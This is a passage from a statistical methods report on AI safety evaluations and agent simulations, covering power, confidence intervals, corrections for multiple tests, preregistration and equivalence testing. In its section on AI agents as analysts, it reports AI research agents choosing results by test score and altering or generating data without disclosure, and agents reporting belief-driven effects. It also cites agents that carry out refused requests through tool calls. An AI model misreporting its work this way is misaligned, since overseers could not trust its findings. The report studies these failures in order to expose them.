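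Some software reports the interaction as half the difference between the differences. This also halves the standard error, so the required number of runs stays the same.

Interactions between safeguards can be large. In the earlier example with mechanisms A and B, the interaction was 5 points and the main effect of A was 3.5, so detecting the interaction would take only about twice as many runs as detecting the main effect. A team that suspects its safeguards overlap should plan enough runs to detect an interaction of the size it suspects.

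### Three to five runs per condition

A permutation test with three runs per condition can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. Four runs per condition can reach 2/70 = 0.029, but only if the two groups don't overlap. A t-test can give lower p-values with three runs, but it assumes the results are normally distributed, and three runs per condition are too few to check that.

When each run simply passes or fails, small samples give very wide intervals. If an agent passes 3 runs out of 5, the exact 95% interval for its true pass rate extends from 15% to 95%. The usual interval, based on the normal distribution, can give impossible results:

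| Passes | Normal | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 15% to 95% | 23% to 88% | 22% to 88% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 48% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 54% to 99.6% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 3.7% | 0.03% to 3.6% |

The figures in the table are our own calculations. The *exact* interval guarantees at least 95% coverage and is usually wider than necessary. The *Wilson* interval contains every pass rate that a simple test would not reject, where the test calculates the standard error from the rate being tested. The *Bayesian* interval here treats all pass rates as equally likely before any runs are observed.

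Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated results from tests of 3 to 100 questions. They knew the true success rate in every simulation, so they could count how often each interval contained it. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. *Bootstrap* intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Python's SciPy library calculates the Wilson interval for 3 passes in 5 with `binomtest(3, 5).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`.

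The 92.5% is an average over success rates from 0 to 100%, and safety failure rates are usually near one end of that range. If a system fails in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no failures. The normal interval then has no width and misses the true rate, so its coverage at this failure rate is only 63% (calculated here).

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns, based on separate simulations, against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100. The accompanying software, evalstats, does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. Krishnamachari, by contrast, recommends the bootstrap for skewed results such as waiting times. This can be reasonable with many runs, but five runs contain too little information about a long tail for resampling to recover it.

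### Rare failures

Seeing no failures is weak evidence that a system is safe unless there are many runs. A system that fails in 3% of runs has a 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure, so a failure rate of nearly 3% is still plausible after 100 runs with no failures. In general, zero failures in n runs give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

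Comparing two rare failure rates takes even more runs. A pass-or-fail outcome with failure rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the formula for telling 2% from 1% becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

runs per condition. At US$10 a run, the two conditions together would cost about $46,000. Telling 20% from 10% takes only about 200 runs per condition, although the failure rate halves in both cases. Precision depends mainly on the number of failures, and even 2,300 runs would produce only about 46 failures in one condition and 23 in the other.

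A team can sometimes count a more common event that leads to the failure, such as a model proposing a forbidden action. This works for a mechanism that changes what the model proposes. But a filter that blocks forbidden proposals could prevent all the harm without changing how many the model makes.

### Power by simulation

The formulas don't cover every design. A study might use a mixed model, have groups of unequal size or measure a slope instead of a difference. The team can then estimate power by running the planned analysis on artificial data:

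1. Choose a true effect and a size for every source of variation, using a pilot or earlier studies.
2. Generate one artificial data set with the planned number of runs, and analyse it exactly as planned.
3. Repeat this several hundred times. The share of significant results is the power.
4. Set the true effect to zero and repeat, to check the rate of false positives.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, used this method to plan a comparison between single agents and teams of agents in customer service. An earlier study by other researchers had found that teams help when the single agent is weak and hurt when it is strong. Yang and Shi planned to test six models in three kinds of customer service, with 50 tasks and three attempts per task in each of the 18 combinations. Their main test was whether the team's advantage declines as the model's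 capability rises, which would give a negative slope. They simulated 400 artificial studies, which they call worlds, for each setting:

| True slope | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies that find a negative slope | 7% | 37% | 74% | 94% | 98% |

From these results, they decided in advance that they would interpret a null result as evidence of a slope smaller than 0.20 in either direction. Fixing the interpretation beforehand was good practice, but the rule was too generous, because 26% of studies would still return a null result if the true slope were −0.20. The false-positive rate was also too high. When there was no true slope, the planned 95% interval lay entirely below zero in 7% of studies, compared with the 2.5% expected of an accurate interval, so the planned intervals were too narrow even for the artificial data.

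The real data were much noisier than the simulation. In the 12 combinations that the main test could use, the slope was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to +0.68. The variance around the fitted line was 18.6 times what chance differences between tasks would produce. The simulation had included only those differences, and had not accounted for how a given model may suit one kind of customer service better than another. Yang and Shi therefore withdrew their planned interpretation and reported that the study could not settle the question. Based on the published interval, the study had 80% power only for slopes of about 1.5 or steeper (calculated here).

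The factorial study of seven SWARM scenarios described earlier could have the same problem. If the effect of audits varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.02, the minimum detectable effect is 0.026. A power simulation without this variation would give 0.006 (both calculated here). A pilot in a single scenario can't measure the variation, so the team should pilot several scenarios or try a range of plausible values for the standard deviation.

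### Why weak studies exaggerate

Low power also inflates the effects that a study finds. If the true effect equals one standard error, the study detects it only when chance makes the estimate at least 1.96 times the true effect. This happens 17% of the time, and the significant estimates are on average 2.5 times the true effect. The table gives the same figures for other effect sizes, all calculated here from the normal distribution.

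| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration when significant | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 2.0 | 52% | 1.4 times | under 0.1% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | under 0.1% |

With five unpaired seeds per setting in SWARM, a difference in toxicity must be at least 0.017 to be significant. If a lever's true effect on toxicity were 0.007, any significant estimate from a study of this size would overstate that effect more than twofold.

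The same thing happens when researchers pick the best of many settings. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026) point out in *Model Capacity Frontier* that the settings that look best in a crowd simulation do so partly because of favourable noise, and that using fewer seeds makes this bias worse.

A team that takes the effect size δ from an exciting pilot result will plan too small a study, because such results tend to overestimate the effect. It should use the smallest effect of interest instead. Calculating power afterwards from the observed effect doesn't help, because it only restates the p-value. For example, a result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%.

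### When runs cost almost nothing

Scripted simulators, by contrast, can be run enough times to make even a negligible difference statistically significant. Raising SWARM's audit probability from 0 to 0.25 changed toxicity by 0.0011. If this difference is real, about 1,800 runs per setting would give an 80% chance of a significant result (calculated here), and that many runs are feasible on a laptop. But the change is only about a twentieth of the 0.02 needed to justify the audit in the marketplace example.

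White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014) argued in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that simulation studies should not use p-values. Researchers can make almost any difference significant by adding runs, so the p-value mostly reflects how many runs they did. Researchers also know beforehand that the conditions differ, because they programmed the difference. White and colleagues recommend reporting effect sizes instead.

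Secchi and Seri (2016), in *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, want to keep the tests but make them stricter. They reviewed 75 agent-based models from 69 articles, most of them in two simulation journals, and found only one article that had used a power analysis to choose the number of runs. They classified 42 models as underpowered, 10 as overpowered and 4 as about right, and could not calculate power for the other 19. One of the overpowered studies had 10,000 runs for each of 16 settings. They didn't know the true effects, so they calculated power for conventional small and medium effect sizes. Average power at the 0.05 level was 53% for small effects and 84% for medium ones, so the conclusion that most studies had too few runs depends heavily on the assumed effect size.

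They propose a power of 95% at a significance level of 0.01, on the grounds that a modeller controls far more than a laboratory researcher does and can usually afford more runs. This multiplies the required number of runs by about 2.3, so the 2-point change in the coding example would take 21 runs per condition instead of 9 (calculated here). Secchi and Seri also give an approximate formula for comparing J settings at these levels:

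n ≈ 14.091 × J^(−0.640) × ES^(−1.986)

Effect size (ES) is the spread of the settings' true means divided by the standard deviation of single runs. For an ES of 0.1, the formula gives 875 runs per setting with two settings and 231 with sixteen. The number falls because the test checks only whether any of the settings differ. A team that wants to know whether one mechanism works should use the formula for two settings.

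White and colleagues' first argument is convincing for simulators that need little compute, but their second isn't always true. For example, SWARM's charge for harm had no effect on toxicity. Neither argument helps a team that can run a simulated town of language-model agents only five times, where noise can easily be mistaken for an effect.

Extra runs only make an estimate more precise. Secchi and Seri worry that too many runs make trivial findings look important, and they call overpowered simulations less reliable, but the problem comes from judging an estimate by whether it differs from zero. With 1,800 runs per setting and an observed change of 0.0011, the 95% interval for the audit effect would extend from about 0.0003 to 0.0019 (calculated here). The effect would be statistically significant but, even at the top of that interval, far too small to matter.

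When runs are cheap, a team can choose their number by the precision it wants. For a 95% interval that extends w to each side of the difference, each condition needs

n = 2 × 1.96² × σ²/w²

runs. In SWARM, an interval of ±0.002 would take about 260 runs per setting.

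## Many tests and many analysis choices

The sample sizes above are for a single test with a 5% chance of a false positive, but most studies run many tests. Testing SWARM's five levers on its four safety measures in all seven scenarios would take 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 tests. If no lever did anything, about seven tests would still be significant by chance. Researchers also make choices that never appear as tests, such as which seeds to report and when to stop adding runs, and these can produce false positives too.

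### Families of tests

A *family of tests* is the set over which a researcher controls false positives together. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive in the family. If nothing works and the m tests are independent, this chance is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

which is 23% for 5 tests, 62% for 19 and 99.9% for 140. SWARM's four measures overlap, because all of them depend on the same probabilities that interactions were beneficial. But even if the four always agreed, the 35 combinations of lever and scenario would produce at least one false positive 83% of the time.

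The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among significant results. Controlling it allows some false positives as long as most of the significant results are real.

A family should contain every test that could have supported the same claim. If a team would claim that governance works after finding an effect in any of 140 tests, all 140 belong in one family. But if the team will call a mechanism effective only if it lowers toxicity in all seven scenarios, it can test each scenario at the 5% level without correction, because a mechanism that does not actually lower toxicity in even one scenario has at most a 5% chance of passing all seven tests.

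### Three corrections on one list of p-values

The table lists the p-values from an invented study's eight tests in order, with the threshold each method applies to them.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
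| 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 0.120 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 0.380 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 0.740 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

Without correction, five results are significant. The *Bonferroni* method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and keeps only the result with p = 0.001.

Holm's method starts by comparing the lowest p-value with 0.05/8. If it passes, the next lowest is compared with 0.05/7, then the next with 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. Here 0.001 and 0.007 pass and 0.020 fails, leaving two significant results. Both methods keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Holm's method never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni's, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that it converts easily into confidence intervals.

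The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method controls the false discovery rate. Each p-value's threshold is 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value that meets its threshold is significant, and so is every result above it in the table. Here the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.024, is below its threshold of 0.025, so four results are significant, including the one with p = 0.020, which misses its own threshold. The method is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively related.

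Holm's method suits a confirmatory claim, where one false positive could lead a developer to deploy a useless safeguard. When screening many factors, some false positives are acceptable, so Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable. With only a few factors, the interval rule for screening designs is safer.

When correcting for multiple tests, the number of runs needed grows slowly with the number of tests. At 80% power, a Bonferroni threshold for 19 tests requires 1.9 times as many runs as a single test, and one for 140 tests requires 2.5 times as many (both calculated here). A scripted simulator can easily produce the extra runs.

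### The case against correcting

Some statisticians oppose correction in exploratory work. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that it protects researchers from chance findings but causes them to miss real ones, and that a scientist exploring data should not have to ignore leads. The choice of family is also somewhat arbitrary. If two teams each test five levers, each corrects for five tests, but one team testing all ten must correct for ten, even though the evidence on each lever is the same.

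These arguments are convincing as long as researchers present the results as leads and report how many tests they ran. Readers who are told that eight of 140 tests were significant can see that chance alone would give about seven. They can't see this if the abstract mentions only the most striking of the eight. Exploratory work can therefore do without correction, but researchers can't then use the same data to confirm the findings.

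### How correction weakens a null result

Correcting for multiple comparisons prevents false positives by making every effect harder to detect, which also makes a null result less informative. In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet adversarial instructions in 54 multi-agent episodes. None of the 19 comparisons was statistically significant after Holm's correction, and Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that the models' safety training was robust.

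The lowest of the 19 p-values had to be below 0.05/19 = 0.0026 for any comparison to pass. Even if each comparison used all the episodes, 27 against 27, this threshold gives 80% power only for effects larger than 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 without correction. An effect of half a standard deviation would have had a 12% chance of passing (all calculated here with a normal approximation). For a yes-or-no outcome, the rate of bad behaviour would have had to rise from about 25% to 75% to be detected reliably.

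Because Holm's method stops at the first failure, finding "none of 19" comparisons significant means only that the lowest p-value was above 0.0026. It could have been 0.003 or 0.3. An estimate and interval for each comparison would show how much harm the data rule out. For a claim of safety, missing a real harm is more dangerous than a false alarm, and correcting for multiple tests makes a miss more likely.

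Aiersilan and Savitt list low statistical power as a limitation of their experiments with language models. But they also describe a "safety-trained paradox", in which agents told to be safe had slightly higher toxicity, and offer an explanation for it. If that comparison was one of the 19, they treated one non-significant difference as real and the others as evidence of no effect.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, handled the same problem more carefully. They tested whether language-model agents that refuse a harmful request in words still carry it out by calling a tool. They ran six models under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. Comparing every pair of prompts within each model gave 18 planned tests, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0028. All 18 were significant at the 0.05 level, and 16 remained significant after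 correction. The paper reported other analyses, such as differences between industries, without correction and labelled them exploratory.

Holm's method would have kept all 18 results. The two that failed under Bonferroni had p-values of 0.007 and 0.017, and after 16 successes their Holm thresholds would have been 0.025 and 0.05 (calculated here). However, each setup had three repeated runs that the tests treated as independent, so the p-values are too low. When Cartagena and Teixeira kept only one run per setup, 13 of the 16 surviving results remained significant. Treating repeated runs as independent affects the conclusions more than the choice between Bonferroni and Holm does.

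They also tested whether blocking forbidden tool calls deters a model from attempting them. No model showed a significant change, and the largest difference was 4.5 percentage points. With about 252 interactions per group, the minimum detectable effect was 10 to 13 points, so they concluded that a smaller deterrent effect was still possible. That range assumes a significance threshold of 0.05, which is right for these uncorrected tests. At the corrected threshold of 0.0028, it would be about 14 to 18 points (calculated here).

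The paper's summary of its contributions is less careful, since it says that models attempt forbidden calls at the same rate with or without enforcement. A single test pooling all six models would have been more informative than six separate tests. With about 1,500 interactions per group, it could have detected an average change of around 5 percentage points (calculated for this report, treating the interactions as independent).

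### Picking seeds and stopping early

No correction can account for choices that a paper doesn't report. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. Single runs of SWARM's strict-governance cell have a standard deviation of 0.0117, so a team that reported its best seed for a useless mechanism and the average for the control would show a drop in toxicity of about 0.014, two thirds of the 0.02 that would justify an audit in the marketplace example. With the best of 20 seeds, the apparent drop would be 0.022.

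Few researchers would do this openly, but dropping runs that "went wrong" can have the same effect if they look harder for faults in runs with disappointing results. SWARM uses the same five seeds in every cell, which is good protection against this.

Tuning one mechanism more than its rival causes a related problem. Suppose a team tries 20 settings of its own mechanism, with five seeds each, and leaves the rival at its default. Even if all 20 settings are equally good, the best average will be about 0.010 below the typical one (calculated here). A fair comparison gives both mechanisms the same number of trials and then tests the chosen settings on new seeds.

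SWARM's breaker threshold of 0.35 is the best of five settings, so its advantage is probably somewhat exaggerated. But if all five settings were equally good, picking the best would produce a dip of only about 0.006 by chance, and the actual dip below the average of the other four was 0.031 (both calculated here). The dip is therefore probably real, and new seeds would give a better estimate of its size.

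Another common practice is *optional stopping*, where a team adds runs until the result is significant. Suppose a team tests after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs per condition and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. If the intervention has no effect, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of at least one in five tests is about 14%. With ten tests it is 19%, and a team that kept adding runs indefinitely would eventually get a significant result. Stopping because the money has run out is harmless, as long as the decision doesn't depend on the results.

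### Changing the outcome or the judge

When a language model scores the outcomes, each choice of prompt and settings is another possible analysis. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, measured how easily such choices create false findings through *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. They asked 20 models to say which of 100 peer reviews were AI-generated, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. All the reviews dated from 2020, so the right answer was presumably none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none when it read the reviews one at a time but between 11 and 13 when it read them in batches of ten, so a researcher who tried both formats could have reported either result.

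Outcome choices can also be careless rather than strategic. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that carry out research projects from idea to finished paper. The task had two equally valid accuracy measures. When the instructions listed the measures in one order, one system, Agent Laboratory, reported only the first measure in all 20 runs. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both. Luo and colleagues found no sign that it chose the more flattering measure, but the arbitrary order of the list still affected which results readers would see.

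### AI agents as analysts

The two systems did worse when choosing which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues gave them five candidate experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0% before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score is equivalent to reporting the best seed. The 200 trials came from 20 projects repeated ten times each, so they aren't fully independent, but the change in The AI Scientist v2 is too large for that to matter.

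The systems also changed their data without reporting it. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% on a task where random errors in the labels should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%. It had used only part of the data or generated its own.

AI agents can also reach opposite conclusions without any obvious error. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, in about 5,000 runs. Every agent had to estimate the same quantity but could choose how to clean the data and which model to fit. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs. Compared with instructions that called the hypothesis implausible, instructions that openly encouraged a search for supporting results raised the share of analyses that supported it by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling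 the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect of beliefs. They gave their agents a short statement of a belief, such as that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them to be rigorous. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents given opposite beliefs reported opposite effects from the same survey, even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses.

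The amount of searching probably explains why the two studies differ. In Miao and colleagues' first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew with each round and widened again when the agents chose what to report. A belief influences the choice among 100 analyses far more than it influences a single analysis. Each agent's search took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a simulation team could easily do the same by accident.

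The prompt can also bias an agent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on published results that could not be reproduced. When the prompt pushed the agents to confirm these results, accuracy fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex.

An agent's search through possible analyses can be rerun, unlike a human's. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) use reruns to learn from an agent's actual choices how its search distorts a test, and then correct the test. The correction is valid in large samples if the agent selects analyses in a stable way. As a simpler check, a simulation team can generate runs with the mechanism off in both groups, label one group "on", and have the agent analyse them as usual. Over many repetitions, the share in which the agent reports an effect estimates the false-positive rate of the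 whole process.

Keeping the logs helps others detect such problems. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find four kinds of flaw in AI-generated research. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects.

### Committing to a plan

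*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan with a date before seeing the results. For a simulation, the plan should fix:

- the software version, the factor levels and any model names, prompts and temperatures
- the formula for the primary outcome, and the judge model if there is one
- the number of seeds, how the team will draw them, and when it will stop
- the rules for excluding or repeating failed runs
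- the family of tests and the correction.

Much of this information is missing even from finished reports. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published evaluation results for AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.

A registered plan is little evidence that a team chose its analysis before seeing results if the team could have run the experiment beforehand. When a clinical trial is registered, its data don't exist yet, but anyone can run a released language model or a scripted simulator in private, choose the analysis that gives the result they want and then register it. Thomas and colleagues propose committing to test the first suitable model released after registration. In their study, the median wait between releases was about ten days.

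They tested this idea by checking whether a setup that produced a false finding with one model did so again with the next. In the task with peer reviews, 17 of 23 false findings disappeared. In a second task, where models compared the calories in two days of food diaries, 32 of 44 disappeared. In the part of the experiment they had preregistered themselves, six of seven disappeared.

The diary result is weaker than it looks. A model counted as giving a false finding if it named the second day as lower in calories at least 53% of the time, when the true rate was about 50%. Random guessing on 100 pairs would reach 53% in 31% of cases, so about 69% of false findings would disappear by chance alone (calculated here). The result still supports the protocol, because a new model gives the researcher little more than a fresh draw, but it also shows that a lax threshold lets many false findings through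 under any protocol.

For a scripted simulator, the equivalent is to use seeds that nobody can know in advance. For example, the team could register a rule that turns the numbers from a future public lottery into seeds.

Anthropic applies the same principle to AI agents that search for ways to fix alignment failures in models. The agents try to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. Another benchmark, which they never see, tests whether the improvement carries over.

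### Fewer tests and planned looks

Choosing one primary contrast in advance reduces the need to correct for multiple tests. Comparing every pair of settings in SWARM's five sweeps would take 60 tests for each outcome. The tax sweep has 15 pairs, and at most one of them, no tax against a 30% tax, would remain significant after Holm's correction. A planned test for a straight-line trend uses all 30 runs in that sweep and gives p = 0.001 (both results calculated here from the published table, treating the runs as independent). A trend test would miss a dip like the one in the breaker sweep, so the contrast has to match the expected shape of the effect.

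A team with several claims can also rank them by importance in advance. It then tests them in order, each at the 5% level, and stops at the first non-significant result. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% without lowering the threshold for any test, but a non-significant result on the first claim ends the confirmatory analysis. For a safety mechanism, toxicity would usually come first and welfare second.

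When runs are expensive, *sequential tests* let a team look at the results early without raising the error rate. With five equally spaced looks, *Pocock's* method requires p below 0.016 at every look. The *O'Brien–Fleming* method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it:

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0084 | 0.023 | 0.041 |

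To keep 80% power, the team must plan for up to 23% more runs with Pocock's method or 3% more with O'Brien–Fleming, but it will often stop sooner if the effect is large. These thresholds assume roughly normal estimates, which is doubtful when the first look covers only five runs per condition. An experiment that stops early also tends to overestimate the effect, because stopping is more likely when chance has inflated the estimate.

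### Specification curves

Sometimes several analyses are equally defensible, and choosing one in advance would hide the disagreement between them. A *specification curve* shows the estimates from all of them in order of size, with the choices behind each estimate listed underneath. For a simulation, a team might cross two toxicity formulas, three judge prompts and two rules for runs that end early, giving 12 estimates of the same mechanism's effect. If all 12 show a drop of more than 0.02, the conclusion doesn't depend on those choices. If only the estimates from one judge prompt show such a drop, the conclusion depends on which prompt the team uses.

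Aiersilan and Savitt made a limited check of this kind by changing the weights of the four signals in SWARM's score. Toxicity changed, but they report that the tradeoffs between safety and welfare stayed much the same. In Bertran and colleagues' curve for a question about television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, so any single analysis would have been misleading.

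The estimates in a curve share the same data, so 12 agreeing analyses aren't 12 independent confirmations and can all reflect the same lucky seeds. Thomas and colleagues also consider such robustness checks an inadequate safeguard against p-hacking, and a researcher can leave out inconvenient analyses. Even an honest researcher's list is likely to be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a fixed list of analysis choices missed about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts.

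Miao and colleagues use AI agents to sample the possible analyses instead of listing them. Their *m-value* is the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They applied it to an earlier study in which human research teams analysed the immigration survey. Of the teams' reported results, 13.5% were among the most extreme 5% of possible results, which suggests some selective reporting.

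However, an m-value depends on which analyses the agents try. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found 32 analytic decisions that appeared in human researchers' models but never in those of either AI agent it tested, and only four that were common among the agents and rare among humans. A reasonable human analysis could therefore look extreme. A typical result can also be wrong if most analyses share a flaw, such as treating every agent in a run as independent.

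## Showing that an effect is absent or small

When Aiersilan and Savitt raised the audit probability in SWARM from 0 to 0.50, average toxicity rose by 0.0013, from 0.2985 to 0.2998. A t-test on this difference gives p = 0.86, but this does not show that audits have no effect on toxicity, because the 95% interval runs from a decrease of 0.015 to an increase of 0.018. The p-value and interval were calculated for this report from the published table.

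A high p-value means only that the estimate is small compared with its standard error, and fewer runs make the standard error larger. If p above 0.05 counted as proof of no harm, a team could declare almost any mechanism harmless by testing it on three seeds.

### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no effect. In an *equivalence test*, the assumption is instead that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest. If the data contradict this, the team can conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

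The standard method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure (TOST), which the statistician Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing versions of a drug. Let d be the observed difference, SE its standard error and Δ the margin. One test asks whether the data rule out a fall of Δ or more, and the other asks whether they rule out a rise of Δ or more:

(d + Δ) ÷ SE and (Δ − d) ÷ SE

Both values must exceed the threshold for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. For the audit comparison, the standard error is 0.00726 and the threshold is 1.86. With a margin of 0.015, the values are 2.25 and 1.89, so the settings count as equivalent. With a margin of 0.010, the values are 1.56 and 1.20, so the test does not show equivalence (all calculated here).

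Equivalently, the test passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −0.012 to +0.0148. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate. The true effect can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once, so the chance of a false claim of equivalence is still at most 5%.

The test also works with unequal limits, such as the fall of 0.02 and the rise of 0.005 in the marketplace example. The 90% interval there excludes a fall of 0.02 but not a rise of 0.005. For these scripted agents, the data are enough to conclude that the audit isn't worth buying, but not that it is harmless.

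### Four possible results

An equivalence test doesn't replace the ordinary test. Running both gives four possible results:

| Result | 95% interval excludes zero | 90% interval lies inside the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Yes | No |
| Equivalent | No | Yes |
| Different and equivalent | Yes | Yes |
| Undecided | No | No |

"Different and equivalent" describes an effect that is real but too small to matter. This result is common in large studies. Patra and Jha give the example of an imagined reading-app trial with 10,000 pupils per group.

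A result in the first row doesn't prove that the effect is large enough to matter, unless the whole interval lies beyond the margin.

### The tax sweep

Aiersilan and Savitt describe toxicity as "largely invariant" to the transaction tax. They use the same words for harm internalization, where toxicity didn't change at all. But raising the tax from 0 to 0.30 raised toxicity by 0.0195, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.032 (calculated here). The whole interval is above 0.005, the largest acceptable rise. The rise may or may not exceed 0.02.

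They also report a companion experiment in which a 15% tax left toxicity "invariant" at 0.31 to 0.34, a range wider than the entire effect in the tax sweep. Without a margin, "invariant" could mean no change at all, an inconclusive result or a small rise.

These intervals treat the seeds as unpaired because the published tables don't give a result for each seed. Pairing wouldn't change the direction of the tax result, since even with the least favourable correlation between the two settings, the paired 95% interval would run from about 0.005 to 0.034. Pairing could matter a lot for audits, where the paired 90% interval would fit inside a margin of 0.010 if the correlation were above about 0.69 (all calculated here).

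### Planning for equivalence

A team that hopes to show equivalence has to plan for it. If the true effect is zero, 80% power requires

n = 2(1.64 + 1.28)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 17.1σ²/Δ²

runs per setting. The formula has 1.28 where the formula for detecting a difference has 0.84, because chance can now push the estimate too far in either direction.

In the audit comparison, σ is about 0.0115. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.010 needs 24 runs per setting, including one for the small-sample correction, and a margin of 0.005 needs 91. With five runs, a mechanism that had no effect would pass the test about a quarter of the time at a margin of 0.015 and about 3% of the time at 0.010 (all calculated here). Failing the test with five runs is therefore not evidence that audits have an effect.

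### Exclusion bounds

The 0.015 margin in the audit example is seriously flawed because nobody set it in advance. It is a round number just beyond the end of the interval. Every data set passes an equivalence test at some margin, so passing at one chosen afterwards proves nothing about whether the effect matters. The data do support a more modest statement, called an *exclusion bound*, which rules out a change of 0.015 or more in either direction. Readers can decide whether a smaller change would matter.

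Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, are careful about this distinction. They studied the effect of replacing a language model that scores research proposals with a newer version. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one and the new Gemma judge was stricter, each by about 0.3 standard deviations. To test whether differences in knowledge explained the gap between versions, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new judges the same facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to +0.158.

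They report that the data exclude an effect of 0.143 or more, but explain that this is not a claim of equivalence, because the bound comes from the data. The caution is justified because the gap on these proposals averaged 0.30 (calculated here), so an effect just under the bound would close almost half of it.

Another of their bounds is much wider. In a replication with Mistral judges on 33 flawed proposals, they compared the effects of correct and mismatched summaries of each proposal's defects. The estimate was −0.082, and the data exclude only effects of 0.427 or more. They write in the appendix that such a result should be read as inconclusive, but they still call it null in the main text.

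A tight bound on an effect is convincing only if the measure could have detected one. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their answers scored 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.0015. As a positive control, Ferrara trained a model to report such changes. Under the same procedure, that model's answers correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs.

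Even this null result covers only one outcome. One Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, which scores exactly 0.5. But it was less confident when its computations had been altered, and its confidence ratings scored 0.647. Ferrara therefore applies the null result only to what the models say, not to their confidence.

### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

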